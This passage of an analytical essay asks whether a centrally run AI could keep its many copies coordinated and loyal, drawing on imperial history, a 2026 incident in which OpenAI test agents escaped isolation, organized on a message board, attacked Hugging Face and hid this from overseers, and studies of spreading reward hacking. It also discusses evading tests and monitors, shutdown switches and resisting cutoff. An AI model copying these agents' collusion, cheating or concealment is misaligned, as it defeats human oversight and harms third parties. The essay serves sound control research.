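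They concede that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world." Some copies must keep what they have learned, so others that have seen less would supervise them. In their example, a research copy works on a problem for a long time, and supervisors who spend much less time on it must approve every new idea or design. The supervisors could not judge every step, but they could stop anything catastrophic. If some drift was effectively random, several copies with slightly different backgrounds could decide the same question separately and go with the majority answer.

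The institution would also test copies in simulated situations, including crises and opportunities for betrayal. A copy might behave well only because it recognized a test, but testers at least as capable as the copy would notice the clues that gave the test away and could remove them, leaving the copy unsure whether the situation was real. Testers could not simulate some things, such as years of experience at a post, and a disloyal copy might wait for a situation they could not fake. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests placing a copy under direct supervision whenever it faces such a situation.

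Testers could also inspect a copy's internal computations. They might find that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested. They could change its beliefs directly to see what it would do if it were sure nobody was watching. A supervisor could monitor only the parts of a copy's thinking that reflect its goals. The supervisor could then notice a change in those goals without reading the argument that caused it, since that argument might corrupt the supervisor too.

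Finally, the institution could keep one central interpretation of its goal. Supervisors would check that each copy was trying to do what the central interpreters wanted and had a reasonable idea of what they would say, rather than checking its understanding of a complicated set of values. A copy that was unsure would ask the interpreters. This should prevent different parts of the institution from developing slightly different values and fighting over them. It also creates a single point of failure, so the essay suggests having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

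If some information repeatedly turned copies against the goal or divided them, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid that information in future. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They also warn that some of these methods could seriously wrong the copies if AI systems have moral status.

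Their estimate is of what would be possible with human-level AI, plenty of investment and an initially sound design. In the case they care most about, the institution also has no serious rivals, so it can use slow and expensive checks. An AI empire with competitors would have to decide how much speed to give up for these checks.

### What experiments suggest about the safeguards

Current evidence supports resets fairly well, at least against drift that comes from a copy's own record. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at the start of its coding tasks but broke it later, so restarting with a clean context would probably have restored its good behavior for a while. Resets are harder to use when a fresh copy needs its predecessor's notes. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that the institution would have to examine those notes before handing them over and know what to remove.

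The case for less-exposed supervisors is plausible, but these experiments leave it largely untested. Project Vend comes closest to testing it, but Cash, the supervisor, was hardly insulated, since it spent whole nights chatting with the agent it managed. Majority voting looks weaker, because it can correct random drift, as the essay proposes, but not drift toward values that the copies share. By the ninth coding task, a vote among the runs of GPT-5 mini would have unanimously favored breaking the rule.

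Simulated tests would need to be long, because a tester who watched only GPT-5 mini's first task would have passed the model. Some agents in Menon and colleagues' experiments also wrote that they might be in a test, so present models sometimes look for signs of a test even without a disloyal plan, and testers would have to hide those signs.

Inspecting models' internals has produced some of the more encouraging results. Lu and colleagues kept their models' internal numbers from moving too far from the values typical of the usual assistant role. On prompts designed to make the models adopt dangerous characters, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall performance on standard tests. But a measure of general character might not detect a copy that stayed polite while pursuing the wrong goal.

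Reading models' internals does not give a center independent checkers either. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, it reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate than the models' answers. The remaining errors were just as correlated as those in the answers.

A central interpretation helps only if copies give it priority over instructions from anyone else. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in their standing instructions and then had a user ask for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Central interpretation also sends more questions to the center, which already has too much to read.

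None of these safeguards removes a fault that was present from the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution starts with copies that are basically aligned with its goal. A reset only restores the saved state, including any faults in it. Resetting Seymour Cash every morning might have ended the talk of transcendence, but Cash would probably have kept approving refunds.

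## What OpenAI's agents did when they could talk to each other

Anthropic appointed Cash to manage Claudius, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents organized itself without anyone appointing a manager. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate tasks in a very hard test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

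METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents worked together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the incident is some evidence about whether copies cooperate, and with whom.

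### Order without an appointed commander

One agent started a message board by asking for help with a task it had decided was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. The first agent did not realize that it had set the example and thought the others had discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it work far longer. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent its findings and handed over its projects. The newcomer became an organizer. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

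METR estimates that the organizer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about a fifth on the first day to about a twentieth by 11 July, as other agents took on the same role. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the organizer. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

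The organizer had no official power over the other agents. The Hudson's Bay Company could withhold a servant's wages, but an agent that ignored an assignment lost nothing except perhaps some help. The organizer probably had influence because it had time to plan and was working on a problem that nearly all the agents shared.

Leadership also changed with the work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a side project that the organizer had not prioritized. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to obtain data from the company, another confirmed it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing. Other agents then directed the attack and divided the work into "lanes". Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

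Most of the agents seem to have joined without being told to. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 of those that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven hoped to learn how their test would be graded, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. Only 25 had received a direct assignment or were following a division of labor.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Activity fell sharply, but by the next day another agent was coordinating much of the remaining activity. This suggests the group could replace its leaders, although it is hard to tell how much their loss mattered because so many of their followers stopped too.

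### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

The agents soon developed a common vocabulary. An "owner" was responsible for a piece of work or a shared resource. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, GO meant that they could act, and VETO blocked a proposal. The agents worked out these rules as they went along and often followed them.

In one team, a shared file disappeared while the agent that owned it was not responding. A teammate had a copy but was not supposed to be the one to restore it. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. Governor Nixon could not have consulted London this way, because a reply would have taken far longer than a few minutes.

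Another agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A leading participant in the attack vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The group could therefore restrain its members as well as encourage them, though METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did.

The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took silence as permission. Another found that somebody had overwritten its team's work despite a HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking a queue others needed, and that the others' requests that it pause had been ignored. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence."

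On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages so that others could check who had sent them, much as a king's seal identified a royal letter. At least 19 agents did so that day, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents understood each other quickly. The founder's first message was a string of abbreviations with hardly any explanation, yet other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This partly supports Patel's hope that copies would rarely misunderstand each other.

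Communicating through the board did not prevent the agents from sharing a mistake. Most of them believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers as well as whether the answers were right. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and by OpenAI's account this did not improve their scores. As with copied checkers, whose errors are correlated, the number of agents that agreed on the belief did not make it more reliable.

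METR thinks the group reached some technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some information could be gathered only by an agent willing to fail its task, or became available only after that agent's run had ended, too late for it to use. The organizer appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. A coordinating agent told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to honor its commitment. The agent appears to have gone ahead after reasoning about fairness.

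On 9 July an agent agreed to run a test that might crash its machine and promised to report back, but no report came. Over the next ten minutes the other agents expressed increasing worry and finally warned everyone not to repeat the test.

These look like the sacrifices that Shulman expected of a superorganism, but many of them may have cost the volunteers little. Let *q* be a volunteer's chance of passing its own task if it does not take part. Suppose the experiment would raise the chance of each of *n* others by *d*. An agent that wants as many passes as possible should volunteer whenever

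*nd* > *q*.

If *q* is 2%, *n* is 300 and *d* is a tenth of a percentage point, the group gains 0.3 expected passes and loses 0.02. An agent that cared fifteen times as much about its own task as about any other agent's would be indifferent between volunteering and not. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, which would put *q* close to zero, so their behavior shows that they were willing to help but not how much they would have given up.

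Agents with more to lose are more informative, and they hesitated. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then called it off minutes before finishing because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Another still had a very large budget and worried that taking part would forfeit its chance. It agreed after others urged it on and it decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". METR could not determine how that experiment ended.

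The agents were still more generous than a selfish worker would have been. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and only occasionally bargained for something in return. METR did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Loyal to each other

The agents cooperated with each other but not with OpenAI, which had told each of them to solve its task by one permitted route. Agents often recognized that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond that route, and one explained why it would take part anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to join. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. One agent, alarmed by an exposed key, reported it to the message board instead.

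In imperial terms, OpenAI was the principal, and its agents had combined against its instructions. An AI center might do better than OpenAI did, because the agents readily accepted assignments from other agents. But the same readiness would also make it easier for a copy in the field to set itself up as a rival center. No one had appointed the organizer, and an agent on the board that didn't know it could not have verified an appointment. OpenAI lists adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misconduct that contributed to the incident. In one of its examples, an agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

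It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from shared weights. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Agents could join the group without sharing the majority's weights, though both models came from the same company. OpenAI believes the agents learned to seek each other out during training in which they were supposed to work together. Copies of a model without such training might have ignored the board.

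The agents also had good reasons to help each other. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. An agent that found a general way to pass would help nearly all the others, and its success took nothing away from them. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what copies do when they need the same scarce resource for their own tasks. The closest case is the quarrel over the blocked queue, in which the agents behaved like rivals.

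The 1,200 were probably not typical of all OpenAI's agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to recruit and less inclined to report the others. Many obedient copies may have kept working alone without knowing the group existed.

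OpenAI also had an ordinary reporting problem. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A security alert led the company to the agents' activity on 19 July, eleven days after the main board appeared.

### What the investigators could see

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, although the agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems during the following week. The investigators could not question the internal model, to which OpenAI had blocked access. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies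 to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

The basic counts seem fairly reliable. The investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period.

Their account of motives and organization is less certain, because they could not read millions of words in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR warns that it may have made the agents' activities look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. That warning applies to the organizer's share of assignments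 and to the reasons agents gave for joining the attack.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, describes one of these misjudgments. An analysis agent did not plainly call an attacker's use of stolen credentials malicious. A second agent then suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from the board, meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding what a swarm of agents is trying to do.

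The investigators could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help. A different company's model might have been a more independent analyst. But a center that investigated its copies would presumably face the same difficulty, since it would need other copies to read the records.

### How a cheat spreads

The Hugging Face incident had no control group, so it cannot show how much the agents influenced each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for such influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Four-fifths of them were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task could not be done.

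Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The word "accepted" had a large effect. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method that works. If so, rejecting the cheat removes only the permission. A center that caught a disloyal copy and published the details might teach the other copies how it was done.

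The center's rules could lead agents to cheat even without a teammate's example. Among agents with no earlier work in view, 30 out of 68 cheated when they read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests, compared with 4 out of 68 without that sentence.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest work of six neighbors. Each network contained one planted cheater, and no work was labeled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Imitation may not explain all of this, because a separate experiment found that agents also cheated more often after seeing honest teammates fail.

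Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning that the test was faulty. In networks where they did, 12% of agents were cheaters after three rounds, instead of 30%. The timing of the warning mattered a great deal in a smaller experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not yet labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat had already been accepted.

The habit did not always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, where the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the 70% figure fell to 39%. Resets looked more effective here than in the simulated investment funds, where fresh agents picked up drift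 from a predecessor's record.

The models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

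Agents in the same group can behave differently. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on mathematics problems and told them not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The false proofs spread through a shared library. About 24% of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, the technology site tbreak reports, but they could not stop the cheating because nobody had given them tools to enforce the rules. Vaid suggests letting honest agents reverse the acceptance of a proof.

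### Why disobedience in an empire usually stayed in one province

Sir Bartle Frere defied London and started a war with the Zulu in southern Africa, but the governors of Ceylon and Hong Kong did not follow his example. They would have heard about it late, and they had no Zulu army on their borders. Servants at several of the Hudson's Bay Company's posts traded privately, but they hardly needed to learn this from each other, since they all handled furs and wanted money.

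A rough model shows how much the audience matters. Suppose *k* others learn of each act of disobedience and each of them imitates it with probability *p*. One act then leads on average to

*R* = *kp*

new ones. If *R* is less than 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) acts, counting the first. Suppose a governor's conduct becomes known to three others, and each has a one-in-five chance of copying it. *R* is then 0.6, and the trouble ends after an average of two and a half cases.

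If a thousand copies read a board, *R* is greater than 1 once the chance that each copy imitates an act exceeds one in a thousand. If the chance is one in two hundred, each act leads to five more until copies that have not joined become scarce. The model treats every copy as equally likely to imitate and ignores the center's response, so it cannot predict a real outbreak. But it fits the speed of the attack on 11 July, when the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent's success.

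Fast communication could spread disobedience among people too, as in the Indian telegraph strike of 1908. The strikers shared an employer and grievances, and they could all hear the news at once, so they were more like AI copies on a message board than governors in separate colonies.

A center could limit the damage by letting copies see less of each other's work. If it divided a thousand copies into sealed groups of ten, neither a bad example nor a useful discovery could reach more than nine others. OpenAI had gone further and put every agent in its own compartment, but 1,200 of them got out.

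## When the links are cut or watched

The case for a centrally run AI depends on messages getting through and staying private. The center deliberately cuts some links when it seals its copies into small groups. Accidents, enemies and the people who run the data centers can cut others, and anyone who taps a link may be able to read the orders sent over it. A cut link brings back delay in its worst form, and a watched link can deter the center from giving orders at all.

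### Two generals who can never be sure

Computer scientists use a puzzle called the two generals problem to illustrate the trouble with unreliable links. Two generals of the same army are camped on opposite sides of an enemy city. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

One general sends another a message to attack at dawn. He won't attack until he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But if the confirmation is lost, the first general will stay in camp, so the second wants an acknowledgment too.

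No finite number of messages can make both generals certain. Suppose some exchange could, and take the shortest one. Its last message might not arrive, and the sender cannot tell whether it did, so the sender must attack either way. The receiver must then attack either way too, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it was not the shortest.

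Loyalty and intelligence do not solve this problem, because the generals already want the same thing and understand their situation perfectly. Identical weights would help two AI copies a little. If both knew the same facts before the link failed, each could work out what the other would decide, or both could follow a rule fixed in advance. But if the plan depends on something only one copy has seen, that copy still has to get the news across the link.

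Near-certainty that a message will arrive is often good enough. If the enemy catches one messenger in ten and a general sends six, the chance that none gets through is one in a million. That calculation assumes that each messenger's risk of capture is independent of the others'. If they all use one road and the enemy closes it, sending six is no better than sending one.

### Waiting for orders or using old ones

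The CAP theorem describes what a divided computer system has to give up. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of it in 2002. The letters stand for three properties:

- **Consistency:** anyone who consults a record gets the latest version or an error message.
- **Availability:** every working machine answers every request, though perhaps with an old version.
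- **Partition tolerance:** the system keeps working when a broken link divides its machines into groups that cannot communicate.

When the link between its parts breaks, a system cannot guarantee both that every query gets a response and that every response is correct. Imagine an AI with half its copies in Europe and half in Asia, all drawing on one depot that holds 100 tons of fuel. The link breaks, and a European copy promises 80 tons to its ships. An Asian copy then checks its own machine to see how much fuel is left. The machine can report 100 tons, which is wrong, or report nothing until the link returns. Better software cannot help, because news of the 80 tons has not reached Asia.

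Orders work the same way if the center's current order is the record. A copy that has lost contact can wait until it hears from the center, which preserves consistency, or carry on with its last order, which preserves availability. If all the copies wait, anyone who can cut a cable can stop them, but if they all carry on, they may promise the same fuel twice.

Each compromise has a drawback. The center could give each half of the AI a quota of 50 tons in advance. If Europe then needed 80 tons and Asia needed 10, Europe would run 30 tons short while 40 tons of Asia's quota sat unused. Or the center could let a group of copies make new decisions only if it contained more than half of them. This would prevent rival centers from giving contradictory orders, but the smaller group would have to stop making new decisions, and if the network broke into three equal parts, all three would have to stop.

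The center could also put a time limit on its orders. Suppose that, as in the earlier examples, one decisive change comes each month on average. Suppose also that a day's work under a good order is worth 1, a day's work under an outdated order does 4 units of damage, and a day of waiting is worth nothing. Carrying on is then better than waiting as long as the chance that the order is outdated stays below one in five, which it does for 6.7 days. The center might tell copies to carry on for six days after losing contact and then stop. But an opponent who learned of this rule would know how long to keep the cable cut.

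Some disagreements that build up during a cut are easy to settle afterwards. If both halves of the AI have been recording the weather, they can combine their records. But they cannot recover fuel a ship has burned or undo a shot a robot has fired.

The theorem matters only for decisions the two sides share. Copies repairing engines in Rotterdam share few decisions with copies repairing engines in Singapore, so they have little to disagree about. A center that expected its links to fail could organize the work so that distant copies shared as few decisions as possible, but it would lose some of the benefit of running everything from one place.

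### What a cut leaves intact

A copy that runs on its own machines keeps all its weights and skills when the link fails. It loses access to new reports, help from other copies and any computing power on the far side of the break. A device that relies on a model in a distant data center loses access to the model as well.

Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, who commanded the German forces in East Africa during the First World War, had very little contact with Berlin, but isolation did not make him a less capable commander. He kept a much larger Allied force occupied for more than four years, and African porters and villagers suffered terribly as a result. He heard about the armistice of 11 November 1918 a few days late, stopped fighting, and surrendered on 25 November.

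Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, had orders not to surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as enemy tricks and held out until March 1974, when his former commander came to the island and relieved him in person. A copy of the AI that was cut off from the center would have a similar difficulty, since an order to stop might come from the center or from someone who had captured the link. Digital signatures, like those the OpenAI agents began using after one agent posted under another's name, would help as long as only the center held the key.

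Old instructions can also be too vague to hold a group together. On 8 August 1942 the Indian National Congress called on Britain to leave India, and Mohandas Gandhi told his followers to "do or die". The British arrested him and the other leaders the next morning. Gandhi had also preached nonviolence, and now nobody with his authority could explain how to follow both instructions. Some followers marched and went on strike, while others burned railway stations and cut telegraph lines. An article in The Hindu suggests that the line cutters may have remembered how much the telegraph had helped Britain against the rebellion of 1857.

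Both sides had therefore lost touch with their leaders in some places. In parts of Bihar and the eastern United Provinces, British control collapsed for days or weeks. But the government still had its army and police, and it put down most of the revolt within about two months. Cutting the lines gave the rebels time and local advantages but did not weaken the government's forces.

An AI would probably lose contact with whole groups of copies rather than with one at a time. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips on one site, and the copies there communicate over cables inside the buildings, so cutting the outside lines would leave thousands of copies still in touch with one another. They could appoint a new center from among themselves more easily than an empire that lost its capital could replace its king. The agents attacking Hugging Face did something similar when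 they found a new coordinator after losing eleven.

Cutting the links might therefore leave the AI with several capable centers instead of none. If they still shared goals, they could presumably reunite when the links were restored. But by then each would have given orders, made promises and formed its own view of events, and each might have good reasons to think the others should give way.

### How often links fail

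Submarine cables suffer roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, most caused by fishing gear and anchors. Users seldom notice because their traffic takes another route. When several cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft kept its cloud service running by rerouting data and warned customers that traffic through the Middle East would be slower.

Places with fewer routes do much worse. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable, and repairs took about five weeks. Governments can also cut off their own countries. The Taliban shut down Afghanistan's internet on 29 September 2025, and connectivity fell to about 1% of its normal level for two days. The shutdown disrupted banks and flights, and aid agencies switched to radio and a few satellite links.

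If decisive changes happened once a month on average, an order would have about a 6% chance of being out of date by the end of a cut as long as Afghanistan's, and a 69% chance by the end of one as long as Tonga's. An AI could cope with many short cuts by letting its copies carry on, but a long one would force it to rely heavily on their judgment.

Extra routes make long breaks much rarer, provided the routes do not fail together. If each of three cables is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are out one millionth of the time. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single event, such as a war in the strait they all pass through, has disabled all three, the AI is cut off about a thousandth of the time. A fourth cable through the same strait would hardly help.

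Satellites avoid the strait, but they carry far less data than cables. This would matter less for orders than for pooled memories. In the earlier example of a reporting tree, 10,000 copies each wrote a report of about 750 words every hour. Those reports total roughly 45 megabytes an hour, which a link of a tenth of a megabit per second could carry. Sharing every copy's complete records or internal representations would take far more capacity. A center with only a satellite link could therefore keep giving orders, but it might know much less about the situation.

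### How Germany lost its cables and then its secrets

Cutting some links can make the remaining ones easier to watch. On 5 August 1914, within hours of declaring war on Germany, Britain sent a ship to cut German cables in the English Channel. Germany could still reach the Americas by wireless or over other countries' lines. Sweden passed on some of its telegrams, and the United States let German diplomats use an American line, hoping to help peace talks. The Swedish and American routes both passed through Britain, where naval codebreakers were reading the traffic.

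In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram intended for his envoy in Mexico by the American route. If the United States entered the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance and support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers soon understood part of the message. American newspapers printed it on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine, and the United States declared war in April. German submarine attacks were also pushing the Americans toward war.

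Britain gained more from reading this telegram than from stopping it. Showing it to the Americans would have revealed that Britain was reading messages on their diplomatic line, so British agents first obtained a second copy in Mexico City, and the government waited more than a month before handing over the text. A center that suspected someone was reading its orders might therefore see no sign of it for some time.

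### Fewer orders or fewer secrets

A center that thinks others may read its messages can send fewer of them or accept that it will reveal more of its plans. If an opponent has a 2% chance of intercepting each order, and any one order would reveal the plan, ten orders carry an 18% risk of exposure and a hundred carry an 87% risk. To keep the risk low, the center would have to state its aims in a few broad orders and leave the details to its copies.

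The king of Spain governed Manila in roughly this way, though he did so because ships were slow. A center that delegates this much depends on its copies' loyalty and local judgment, even if its links work perfectly.

Copies of an AI are alike, so a center can predict what they will do. An opponent who intercepted an order and held the weights could do the same by trying the order on another copy. The British codebreakers who read Zimmermann's telegram had no comparable way to test how his envoy would respond. The company that trained an AI would ordinarily have the weights, and a rival might steal them.

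Modern encryption makes a tapped cable much less useful to an outsider than it was in 1917, but it does not protect messages from whoever controls the machines that run the copies. AI companies already monitor their own models at work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches.

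Watching the links is expensive because there is so much to read, and operators who use AI to watch AI face the same problem of attention as the center. Watching is valuable even if the watchers miss a good deal, because a center that can't tell which of its orders they will notice has a reason to send fewer.

### Stopping the copies themselves

Operators can also stop the copies, which is simpler than cutting the links between them but also takes time. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

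OpenAI's *Control Room*, published that November, describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This reduces what an agent writing 50 tokens a second can produce before it stops from about 450,000 tokens, the length of several novels, to 1,750, or a few pages. The 35 seconds don't include the time people or software take to notice the trouble and decide what to do. If that takes a quarter of an hour, shortening the 35 seconds saves little more.

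OpenAI also built the system to stop model output if the control system fails. In terms of the CAP theorem, the company chose waiting over carrying on. This makes sense for an operator who fears what an unsupervised copy might do, but an AI center that expected enemies to attack its links would want its copies to keep working when cut off.

The system covers OpenAI's research machines, which the company controls. According to Stan, experts doubt that a switch would be enough for every large model, because such models run in data centers around the world, some of which may belong to other companies. US lawmakers have nevertheless proposed requiring shutdown systems. One bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system, but the company could stop only the copies it can reach.

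An AI center would therefore face a trade-off in where to put its copies. Keeping them at a few large sites would give them short, fast links that outsiders could hardly cut, but an operator or a government could stop a large share of them by shutting down one site. Spreading them over thousands of small sites would make them harder to stop all at once, but the links would be longer and could break or be tapped in more places.

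### Shutting down the internet

An AI is hardest to stop once it has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do about such an AI at short notice and without other countries' help. He leaves aside local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and considers three drastic ones: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue AI.

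There are several ways to attempt an internet shutdown, and all of them would probably leave some traffic flowing.

| Target | Who would have to act | What might keep working |
|---|---|---|
| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organizations, nine of them based in the US | Stored copies of the directory, mostly for about a day, and connections that do not need names |
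| The routes that large networks announce to each other | Nearly all the main backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Smaller and private networks |
| Exchange points and submarine cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private cables and lines within countries |

The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. But much of the traffic passes through far fewer places. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But he considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

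A partial network shutdown would make it harder for an AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. It might disrupt the pooling of information between copies more than the sending of brief orders, which needs very little capacity. Even a complete network shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, since every copy would still be running on its own machine.

Shutting down the internet would also hurt the people who ordered it. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and armed forces all depend on it, and so would any campaign to find and delete the remaining copies of the AI. An AI that had prepared for the shutdown might cope better than a government that had not. This is the main reason to doubt that a shutdown would favor the humans, though a short one might still be worth the damage if it interrupted an attack at a critical moment.

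The other options look no better. A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer considers programs that hunt the rogue AI relatively more likely to work, but they do not exist yet and might also escape control.

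He concludes that governments should prevent such an emergency if they can, and agree on a joint response before one happens. Agreeing during a crisis could be slow. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack to shape the international response. Once governments began to shut down the internet, they would also find it harder to confirm a joint plan, the same problem the two generals face.

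## Machines and people who must decide on the spot

Even a link that nobody cuts or watches is too slow for some decisions. A robot carrying a tray of glasses must correct its grip or balance almost at once if it slips or bumps a chair, or if a glass starts to slide. Suppose decisive changes come every 50 milliseconds on average and the command delay is 200 milliseconds. The formula for stale orders gives 1 − e^(−4), so about 98% of the center's orders would arrive out of date. That share would fall to about a third with a 20-millisecond delay and about 2% with a one-millisecond delay.

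The center could still choose the robot's task. If the right task changes only once every ten seconds, a delay of a fifth of a second makes about 2% of those orders out of date. The formula also overstates the problem where movement is predictable. If the center can predict where a rolling ball will be in a fifth of a second, it can aim its order there, but it cannot do the same for a slip that has not happened yet.

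### A fast controller under a slower planner

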